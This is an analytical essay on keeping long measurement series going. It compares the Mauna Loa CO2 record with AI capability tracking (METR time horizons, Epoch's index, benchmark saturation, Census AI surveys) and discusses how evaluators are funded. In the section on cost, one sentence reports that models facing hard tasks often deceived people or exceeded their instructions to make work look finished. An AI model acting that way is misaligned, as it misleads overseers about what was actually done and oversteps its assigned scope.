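Some monitoring deserves to end. The Scandinavian network deserved to, and so, presumably, did many of the New Zealand grassland programs that never reported results. If funders treat every threatened series as another Mauna Loa, they have no way to choose among them.

In August 2026 NSF asked scientists and the public how it should choose. NSF's *Request for Input on Future Ocean Observing Priorities* asks which existing observations to keep, how to measure their value over time, and how to balance new technology against more data from established instruments. These are sensible questions, but the agency asked them after it had already taken an array out of the ocean. The history of the five records suggests four that a funder should answer first:

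1. Can the series detect a change large enough to matter, soon enough for someone to use the result?
2. Can another series take over, and have the two overlapped for long enough to join them?
3. Would less frequent measurements do nearly as well?
4. What would be impossible to recover if the decision turned out to be wrong?

The Scandinavian network failed on the first question. In 1981 the Scripps program came closer to failing on the second than its supporters usually admit, because NOAA's series could have continued the graph. Scripps passed mainly because of its reference gases and its ability to correct the older data. A funder who looked only at the two graphs would have missed this, so the second question has to cover standards and staff as well as readings.

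Measuring less often can save money with little harm to the estimated trend. If scientists used only every second month in the earlier example, the correlation between the noise in successive carbon dioxide averages would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, so each value would carry more new information. By the same approximate formula, the error in the trend would grow by less than 1 percent. They would lose detail about short events such as El Niño, and the savings might be small, since a station needs a road, power and calibrated tanks however often it takes readings. Halving the number of trips could save a good deal when someone has to collect flasks by ship or aircraft.

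The list deliberately omits the number of recent discoveries. By that measure, Halley was a poor investment for more than 25 years. Nichols and Williams propose asking whether observations can distinguish between competing hypotheses, which would have been a better test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone. After that, even a year with no change at Halley was useful evidence about how fast the damage was happening.

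The fourth question favors caution, because a funder can still end a series next year but can't go back to measure a year it missed. But if that always settled the decision, no series would ever end, and permanent records would gradually use up the budget. A funder that ends a series can limit the harm by announcing the closing date at least a year ahead, paying for a final comparison with whatever series will continue, and storing the raw data, calibration records and some of the reference materials. NSF's plan for the ocean network would have kept the data available, but it gave users less than two months' notice before the last of the Endurance Array came out of the water.

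## How AI progress is tracked over time, and what breaks the series

A funder choosing among long records needs readings that stay comparable from year to year. Operators of carbon dioxide instruments can keep their readings comparable by maintaining their reference gases. This is harder for artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers mostly measure AI systems, or models, with tests that soon stop being useful. Within a year or two, the best models often score so near the top that a test no longer tells them apart, which researchers call saturation. A trend series in AI lasts only if someone keeps replacing the tests and linking the old results to the new ones.

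### The main series in late 2026

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, with estimates for models going back to 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long people took, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

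The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. Models usually finish them several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

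Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series in a METR post of November 2026, which reports that models' skills at AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

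The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI launched it in 2025 and fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

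Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that began in 2017. It collects other people's figures on research, investment, test scores and public opinion, so it has no single latest value. Its 2025 edition reported that scores on three tests introduced in 2023 had risen by 19, 49 and 67 percentage points within a year. That is good evidence of fast progress on those tests, but readers can't compare the gains with those in the 2017 edition, which used different tests.

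AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. But when the organizers asked a similar-sounding question in 2023, about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions produced dates 69 years apart, while the forecast for every task moved by 13 years between the two surveys.

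Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, and in September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The first result was 3.7 percent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The figure for September 21 to October 4, 2026, was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Much of the increase came from a change in the question.

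### Joining an old test to a new one

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind Epoch's index. They assume that each model has a single ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty.

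The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one test, a set of language puzzles called WinoGrande, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Suppose an old test has those values and a new one has just appeared. Two models have scores on both tests, and a third has a score only on the new one.

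| | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| Model 2 | 95.3% | 50% | 3 |
| Model 3 | not tested | 88.1% | 4 |

Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The old test scores give Model 1 an ability of 2 and Model 2 an ability of 3. Their scores on the new test give α(2 − D) = −2 and α(3 − D) = 0, so the new test has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. Model 3's score gives 2(C − 3) = 2, so its ability is 4. It would have scored about 98 percent on the old test, only 3 points more than Model 2, compared with a gap of 38 points on the new test.

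The join needs at least two shared models. With Model 2 alone, the new test's difficulty would still be estimated at 3, but its slope would be unknown. Model 3's ability would be 5 if the slope were 1, and 3.5 if it were 4.

Small errors in scores near the top of a test also cause large errors in estimated ability. If Model 2 had scored one point higher on the old test, at 96.3 percent, Model 3's estimated ability would have been 4.5. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so on a scale like theirs that one point would count as almost a year of progress. Joining two tests is safer while several models still score well below the top of the old one.

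The real dataset is more robust than this example. It has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and the many models that tests have in common help to average out errors. Still, about four-fifths of the possible model-test pairs have no score, and Ho and colleagues had to leave out models with results on three or fewer tests.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a test stays useful. A score climbs from 10 to 90 percent as ability rises by 4.4/α, which takes about 8/α years at 0.55 units a year. A test with a slope of α = 4 is therefore useful for about two years. Test writers can extend that time by including a wider range of questions, but then fewer questions will separate two models of similar ability.

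Giving each model a single score is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. The scores also depend on the choice of tests, because splitting one test into two would double its weight in the index. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal tests. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal data to the public data, according to *Epoch AI*, an entry in a set of online notes.

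The method has predicted reasonably well. Ho and colleagues converted ability into METR's time horizon using a formula they had fitted to METR's earlier figures. Extending their trend by 13 months from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 27 hours for September 2026, not far from the working week METR later reported.

A joined series can also reveal a change of pace quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when the rate did not change, their method still raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. The detection time is short partly because they accepted much weaker evidence than climate scientists require for trends.

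### Saturated tests and changed setups

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was in use for only 14 months, which left little time to run it alongside its successor. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved; Epoch declared the tier saturated. The later score was on a revised set of problems, so the two scores do not come from exactly the same test.

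METR's tasks stayed useful for no longer. METR released a larger set, version 1.1, in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it "nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, according to Faisal.

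The reason is probably practical. If three experts each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that task would cost $12,000. Fifty such tasks would cost $600,000, three times the yearly sum that Weart gives for the Scripps program, and some of the experts would fail at the tasks. Comparing models with real human times was METR's nearest equivalent to Keeling's manometer, and it becomes slower and more expensive as the models improve.

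A score also depends on the setup used to run the model. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 percent with the standard one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. A chart of the highest reported scores would put OpenAI's model well ahead, but on the standard setup it is almost 9 points behind. The developer's setup may be a fairer guide to what customers can achieve, so there is a case for reporting both scores, but a trend line has to use the same kind of setup throughout.

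### Two rewordings at the Census Bureau

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function. Measured use jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old wording had missed.

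The new question is better because it counts companies that use AI only in one department, such as accounts, but changing the question broke the old trend. A Census economist opposed the change for that reason, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a post by the payments company Ramp, which supported the change.

The Bureau could have limited the damage by asking both versions of the question for a short time. If 20,000 businesses answered in a fortnight, with half getting each version, the standard error of the difference under simple random sampling would be about half a percentage point, which is small compared with a step of 7 points. This would have measured the step in late 2025, but not in 2023, when it could have been a different size because businesses may have divided their use of AI differently between production and office work.

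The new series was still useful on its own. AI use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), then rose to nearly 25 percent by early October.

The question changed again on October 19, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The note should limit confusion, and Fortune was still reporting a figure of about a quarter in December. But the Bureau had changed the wording twice in a year, the second time for political reasons.

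Other surveys can't bridge the break in the series because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in Ramp's payment data bought an AI product in September 2026. McKinsey's figure is nearly nine in ten, but more than a third of its respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Keeping old models

Researchers can extend a new test backward in time only if they can still run the old models. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its test, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). It did not re-estimate the rest because some were no longer publicly available, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, so the two versions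 appear consistent for the models METR re-estimated.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that define a trained model. OpenAI publishes a useful schedule of when users will lose access to its retired models, but the schedule does not commit the company to keeping anything.

Withdrawing a model at short notice can badly disrupt research that uses it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, a programming model, only a few days' warning that it would be withdrawn. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers.

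A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month in ordinary cloud storage. Access is a harder problem than storage. METR can't use weights on a company's servers unless the company lets it run them, and Anthropic's promise would lapse if Anthropic closed. Models with openly published weights are safer because anyone can keep a copy, but someone still has to save the surrounding software and settings, much as Scripps needed its old analyzers as well as its old tanks.

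### Trackers that stopped

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started a pilot project called AI Progress Measurement in 2017. Staff and volunteers gathered results from research papers into a public file and plotted them over time. The project's leader, Peter Eckersley, left for another organization in 2018, and updates then tailed off, most likely because he had gone.

Some of its results went into Papers with Code, a website founded in 2018 that tracked the best reported scores on thousands of tests. Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in 2019. The site closed abruptly in July 2025, with little explanation from Meta, and began redirecting visitors to the code-sharing site GitHub. Copies of the old data survive, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a replacement centered on popular new papers. The closure also affected Stanford's AI Index, which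 had used Papers with Code for some of its charts.

Hugging Face had already ended its own tracker, the Open LLM Leaderboard. From 2023 the leaderboard ran the same tests on openly available models, eventually more than 13,000. This made its scores more comparable than those on Papers with Code, where researchers reported their own results. In 2024 the company replaced all six tests because models were nearing human scores on several of them and some models seemed to have trained on the questions. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025. The people who ran it argued that the tests were becoming obsolete and might push developers in unhelpful directions.

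That decision was defensible because another year of results would have added little. It was more like the end of the Scandinavian carbon dioxide network than the threats to Keeling's funding. The case for closing Papers with Code was weaker, since the site could have kept adding new tests as old ones saturated.

### No equivalent of parts per million

Carbon dioxide concentration is a physical quantity with a fixed unit, so a chemist who lost every reference tank could make new ones with a manometer or a balance, and 400 ppm would mean the same as before. A score of 174 on the Epoch index places a model relative to others on a changing collection of tests. If those models and tests disappeared, nobody could recreate the scale.

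A percentage score depends on how the test gives credit. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own index of AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra led a test of document analysis with 33.2 percent. The test has 1,275 criteria across 100 documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. This strict rule means models take longer to reach the top score, so the test stays useful for longer. It also lowers scores considerably. If each document has one task, with about 13 criteria, a model that met 92 percent of them independently would score about a third, while the same answers would score 92 percent if the test gave credit for each criterion.

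*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of human time, the unit that makes METR's scale look more physical, are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Across the paper's 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

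The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast. That factor equals a little over four months of progress at the latest doubling rate. A constant error shifts every horizon by the same factor without changing the trend, as the carrier-gas effect did at Mauna Loa. An error that grows with task length could also make the doubling time wrong. This could have happened if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

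Test scores are also only a proxy for useful work, whereas the concentration of carbon dioxide is itself what warms the planet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the models at the top of Epoch's index met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best model had nonetheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year, so progress on such work may be harder to see.

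In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is very large. He compared extrapolations from the tests with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their models internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference probably comes from converting Epoch scores into METR horizons, and some from differences between the companies' tasks and METR's. These could plausibly account for a factor of two or three, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain that way.

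AI is easier to measure than the atmosphere in one respect, because gaps in model testing can be filled later if someone keeps the models and the means to run them. A researcher with a saved copy of a 2023 model can give it a test written in 2026, but nobody can now collect the air of March 1964. Gaps in surveys are also permanent, since nobody can go back to 2024 and ask businesses the question that the Census Bureau introduced in 2025. This makes the Bureau's count the AI series most like the Mauna Loa record.

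## Ways to keep AI measurement funded when nothing seems urgent

The Census Bureau will probably still exist in ten years, whatever happens to its survey questions. Most groups that test AI models are young and depend on donations, and several have close ties to the companies whose models they test. Money was plentiful in 2026, so nobody yet knows which of their measurement series would survive a loss of interest.

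### Who pays in 2026

METR got its first large sum, about $17 million, in October 2024 from donors brought together by the Audacious Project, a fundraising program at the conference organization TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months (METR, *Updates*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile essay by Gyges (2026), puts METR's staff at about 35. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the new money would last about four years, or less if METR keeps hiring.

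METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The companies do let METR use their models free of charge. Gyges objects that this is a gift of the companies' main product, worth millions of dollars. METR could pay for publicly available models instead, but it can't buy access to models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier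 Risk Report* notes, and any of them could refuse to take part next time.

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* itemizes roughly $50 million in gifts, about 96 percent of it from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The four largest grants arrived in April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026, and the last was for $22.7 million. Epoch was trying to raise only $3 million more when it published its *Epoch impact report 2025*. It also does paid work for AI companies, on condition that it keeps full editorial control over what it publishes.

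One of these contracts caused a dispute. OpenAI paid Epoch to write 300 problems for the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI owns the problems and has all the solutions except 50 that Epoch decided to withhold. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as the sponsor. The funding became public on December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI advertised a score of 25.2 percent for o3, against a previous best of 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

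The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told them an AI company was paying, and promised to disclose such arrangements from the start in future.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders couldn't rule it out, because Epoch was still completing the set of 50 when it responded to the complaints. Even the finished set could expose only a large unfair advantage, because a score of about 25 percent on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

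OpenAI's ownership of the problems could cause trouble later. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. If Epoch closed, another group would need OpenAI's consent to continue the series, even though it would be measuring OpenAI's models. Keeling would have been in a similar position if an oil company had owned his reference tanks.

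Stanford's AI Index also takes money from companies it covers. Google and OpenAI support it, according to *Stanford's big AI report is out. Here are the most important takeaways* (2026), and Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* also names NSF and Open Philanthropy as supporters. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists members from Anthropic and Google on the steering committee. Company money is probably less of a danger here than at Epoch, since the AI Index mostly collects other people's figures. Some of those figures come from Epoch, though, so the two publications can agree because they use the same data.

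The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. They don't need to find donors, but their budgets depend on ministers and legislators. The British institute is also one of METR's donors. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the standards bureau that failed to replace Keeling's reference gases in the 1980s. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress must vote separately to provide the money.

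### What a loss of interest would test

Interest could fade because AI progress slowed, or because officials and donors turned to something else while it continued. As an example of the first, Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them, then dropped it, apparently because progress was slower than the company had hoped (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*). Slow progress was a useful finding, and anyone forecasting the effect of robots on warehouse jobs would have wanted results for 2018 and 2019 as well.

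A real slowdown can also look like a saturated test. Suppose the best model scores 95.3 percent on a test of 300 questions. The best score a year later would be 98.4 percent under the formula of Ho and colleagues, with a slope of 2 and their usual gain of 0.55 units of ability a year, or 97.2 percent if the rate of progress had halved. Each of these two scores has a standard error between 0.7 and 1 point, so nobody could confidently tell them apart. On a harder test where the best model started at 50 percent, the scores would be 75 and 63 percent, an obvious difference.

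Someone therefore has to pay for the harder test while the old one still seems adequate. A group could build the harder test later and run old models on it, if it still had access to them, but governments would learn about the slowdown late.

METR's series was too imprecise to settle such a question in April 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the latest doubling rate. That estimate alone could not have shown whether progress had stopped several months earlier.

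A slowdown would probably reduce the money available too. Gyges writes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Epoch keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that the stocks would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense if the danger is a boom, but in a slump Epoch's savings would shrink just as its donors became poorer and less interested.

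The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026, up from $400 million in 2025, and that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million, up from nothing. These totals cover all kinds of AI safety work, and much of the money depends on how well a few companies do.

If AI progress slowed, measurement groups would save some money because their tests would stay useful for longer. At half the rate of progress, they would need new tests about half as often. They would not save this money if attention moved elsewhere while the models kept improving.

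### An endowment

An endowment pays for a series from investment returns. At a return of 4 percent above inflation, $50 million provides $2 million a year indefinitely, enough for about four people if each costs $500,000, which is a guess. If the series becomes more expensive each year, the fund has to be larger, equal to the first year's cost divided by the difference between the return and the yearly growth in costs.

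| Yearly growth in costs above inflation | Endowment needed to start at $2 million a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50 million |
| 1% | $67 million |
| 2% | $100 million |
| 3% | $200 million |
| 4% or more | No amount is enough |

A fund that spends its capital can be much smaller than one that spends only its returns. About $16 million would provide $2 million a year for ten years, which might be long enough to get through a period when there is little interest in AI measurement.

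Donors have recently committed more than $50 million to METR, so they could afford an endowment of that size. Persuading them to lock the money away would be harder, because a donor who expects the next three years of AI development to be decisive has a good reason to spend it on research now.

An endowment of only $5 million would have produced the $200,000 a year that Weart gives as the cost of the Scripps program. Nobody raised that sum, so we don't know how well an endowment would have worked. It would probably have prevented the staff cuts of 1973 and the loss of half the budget after 2010. But it couldn't have stopped the Weather Bureau from closing the observatory in 1964 or lava from reaching the power line in 2022.

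The nearest example in AI is the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (AI100). Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed it, and Stanford accepted in 2014. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded it, according to GeekWire. Every five years, a new panel answers the same questions about the state of AI. Horvitz wanted "an enduring process" that would be reinvented as the field changed, according to Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015).

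The study has lasted more than a decade, and another report is due in 2026. But its panels write expert reviews, which are far easier to sustain than a test series because they don't need new problems or access to unreleased models. The panels also report too rarely to track scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for 14 months, so four such tests in succession could stop being useful between two reports.

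### Grants that always have several years left

A funder can offer some of the same security without a permanent fund by making a five-year grant and deciding each year whether to add another year. If it refuses, the group still has four years of money. For a series that costs $2 million a year, the funder has to commit $10 million at the start, but it spends no more each year than it would with annual grants.

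The notice gives a group time to look for another sponsor and to run its tests alongside a successor's. Users of NSF's ocean sensors had less than two months' notice. More notice would also have helped Keeling in 1973, when NSF cut his staff before they had finished correcting the old data.

Mauna Loa's history also suggests that advance notice of a grant's end isn't enough. By Keeling's account, NSF made clear in 1979 that his new grant would be the last, yet he seemed to have run out of sponsors at the start of 1981. In 1964 his warnings had no effect until the analyzer stopped. Other funders may see four years of remaining money as a reason to wait. A grant could therefore set a date, perhaps two years before the money runs out, by which the group must either have a new sponsor or begin a final comparison with another series.

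Private foundations can make such promises more easily than governments. Congress votes on most research budgets each year, and in 2026 the White House budget office held back money for NOAA's monitoring staff even after the government had approved it.

### A statistical office or a legal duty

Whittlestone and Clark want governments to do much of this work themselves. They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. In their view, government staff would produce results that officials could use and would learn enough about AI to advise other departments. They add that projects at think tanks and companies can be short-lived.

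Facial recognition is one of their examples. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested several companies' systems once and found that they worked less well for some groups. In 2019 NIST evaluated more than a hundred systems. A government laboratory could repeat such tests for years without having to persuade a donor that each round would produce a discovery.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, companies would fund measurements that served their own commercial interests. FrontierMath partly fits this prediction, since OpenAI paid for the problems and used the results in its marketing. But Epoch kept the right to publish results for every company's models, and METR built its series without taking company money. The warning came partly from the industry, since Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic. He also sits on the AI Index's steering committee.

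Part of their proposal is now out of date. In 2021 they expected governments to test products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. Such tests would miss the models that companies use only internally, which METR considered important enough to examine for its risk report. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. It also warns that existing tests often miss important abilities, so a company could report every required score without revealing much about what its models can do.

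NOAA's measurements on Mauna Loa are good evidence for giving a series to a permanent agency. They have run since 1974, with an interruption for the eruption. But the Weather Bureau had earlier dropped carbon dioxide research to focus on forecasting, and the administration has twice proposed closing NOAA's research office. A statistical office should be safer from such cuts, because keeping series going is its main job. It can still damage a series through political or technical changes, as the Census Bureau's two rewordings show.

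A law can make a measurement harder to cancel. The Senate Appropriations Committee provided substantial extra money for the 2030 census in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, because the count is "a constitutional obligation". The Census Bureau's question about AI has no similar legal protection.

Most legal duties are weaker than a constitutional one. In 1978 Congress made NOAA responsible for a national climate program, but three years later it could not afford to take over Keeling's work. Legislatures can easily enact a duty without funding it, and an agency can easily neglect an unfunded duty. An agency can also meet its own target and still fall short of what users need, as the standards bureau did with its reference gases.

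A law requiring an agency to publish AI measurements that can be compared from year to year would be better than one naming a particular test, which would soon be obsolete. The law should also require the agency to run the old and new methods together whenever it changes them. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but separate evaluations by each company don't form a comparable series.

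### A levy on developers

Governments could charge AI developers a small fee and give the money to evaluators the developers did not choose. The AI Index puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, so a charge of 0.001 percent on that amount would raise about $2.9 million.

Revenue from such a levy would fall if investment collapsed. A fixed annual fee for each large developer would be steadier, and a reserve of $10 million built up in good years could fund a series costing $2 million a year through five bad ones. But companies that paid for the measurements would expect some say in them, and a legislature short of money could spend the reserve on something else.

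Industry money has supported the Mauna Loa record, though never through a levy. Car and oil companies created the foundation that paid for Keeling's first survey, and power companies helped him in 1982. There is no sign that their money distorted his results. But those companies couldn't alter the air that reached Keeling's instruments, whereas an AI developer can train a model to do well on a known test or decline to have it tested. A levy would take control of the money away from developers, but it wouldn't give evaluators access to the models.

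### Several funders and two series

The Mauna Loa history most strongly supports having several possible sponsors. NSF and then DOE stepped in when another agency withdrew, and the British plankton survey also survived by finding new funders. METR is better placed than Epoch here because it has a long list of donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the British institute.

The donors may not be as independent as the list suggests. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's money to a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organization, but admits being unable to prove that Coefficient intended METR to receive it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences each support both METR and Epoch. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the donors to the Scripps program, founded Schmidt Sciences. Many of these donors give because they worry about the risks of AI, so a long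 period without visible danger could change their minds at about the same time.

Adding funders also makes it easier for each one to leave the others to pay. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance who would pay if one of them withdrew. Three foundations that each gave a third of a $2 million annual budget could promise to cover a missing share for two years. If one left, each of the others would pay about $330,000 more per year. Keeling had to arrange each rescue when the money had already stopped or was about to, and he needed luck each time.

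A second series costs more but protects against error. METR and Epoch already provide something like this, because METR measures the length of tasks and Epoch combines many tests into an index. The two groups are not entirely separate, since they built a software test together and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a coauthor of the paper behind Epoch's index, now works at METR. Scripps and NOAA overlapped in similar ways.

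Two AI series also need access to the same companies' models. If OpenAI stopped letting outsiders test its models, both would lose data at the same time, much as both carbon dioxide analyzers stopped when lava cut the power. A government institute with a legal right of access would be a better second source than another charity with the same donors. It would not have to double the cost, because testing about ten important models a year, including a few older ones, on its own private tasks would show whether the main series had drifted.

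### Where the comparison with Mauna Loa breaks down

Carbon dioxide monitoring and AI measurement are very different fields, so lessons from one may not apply to the other. Whittlestone and Clark compare AI monitoring with inflation and traffic statistics, which governments pay for because they use them constantly. One surviving record can't show which funding arrangement works best, and the Scripps program never had an endowment, a levy or a rolling grant. The history is more useful for showing how funding can fail. Some of the arguments above don't depend on it, such as the danger of relying on one donor for nearly all of a group's gifts.

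Cost is a more serious objection. Keeling's group had to maintain its instruments, but the air did not become harder to measure as carbon dioxide increased. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 report. If the length of the hardest tasks doubles every 3.6 months, the cost of paying people to complete them rises about tenfold a year, which no endowment can match.

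Longer tasks are also harder to grade. A computer can check whether a program works, but METR's researchers had to judge the models' designs for new evaluations themselves, according to Newsroom America. According to METR's progress report, models facing hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or make it look finished. Staff therefore have to check whether a successful run was genuine, which Keeling did not have to do when measuring air.

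These costs make it unrealistic to promise permanent funding for everything METR does. Permanently funding a small core would be more affordable. The core could consist of saved test results and software, access to old models, and a regular comparison of old and new tests. Ordinary project grants could pay for the new tests, which are more likely to attract funders looking for new ideas. But the core becomes much less useful if nobody pays for new tests during a funding slump, so the permanent fund would need a reserve to pay for an occasional new test.

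Money can't solve the problem of access. The AI Index's co-chairs wrote in 2026 that leading developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm their claims. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges replies that Anthropic could withdraw that access at any time. Scripps has also worked for decades at a site run by another organization, NOAA, but NOAA has no commercial reason to prefer a particular reading. A contract that required a year's notice before ending access would help, and a legal right of access would be stronger.

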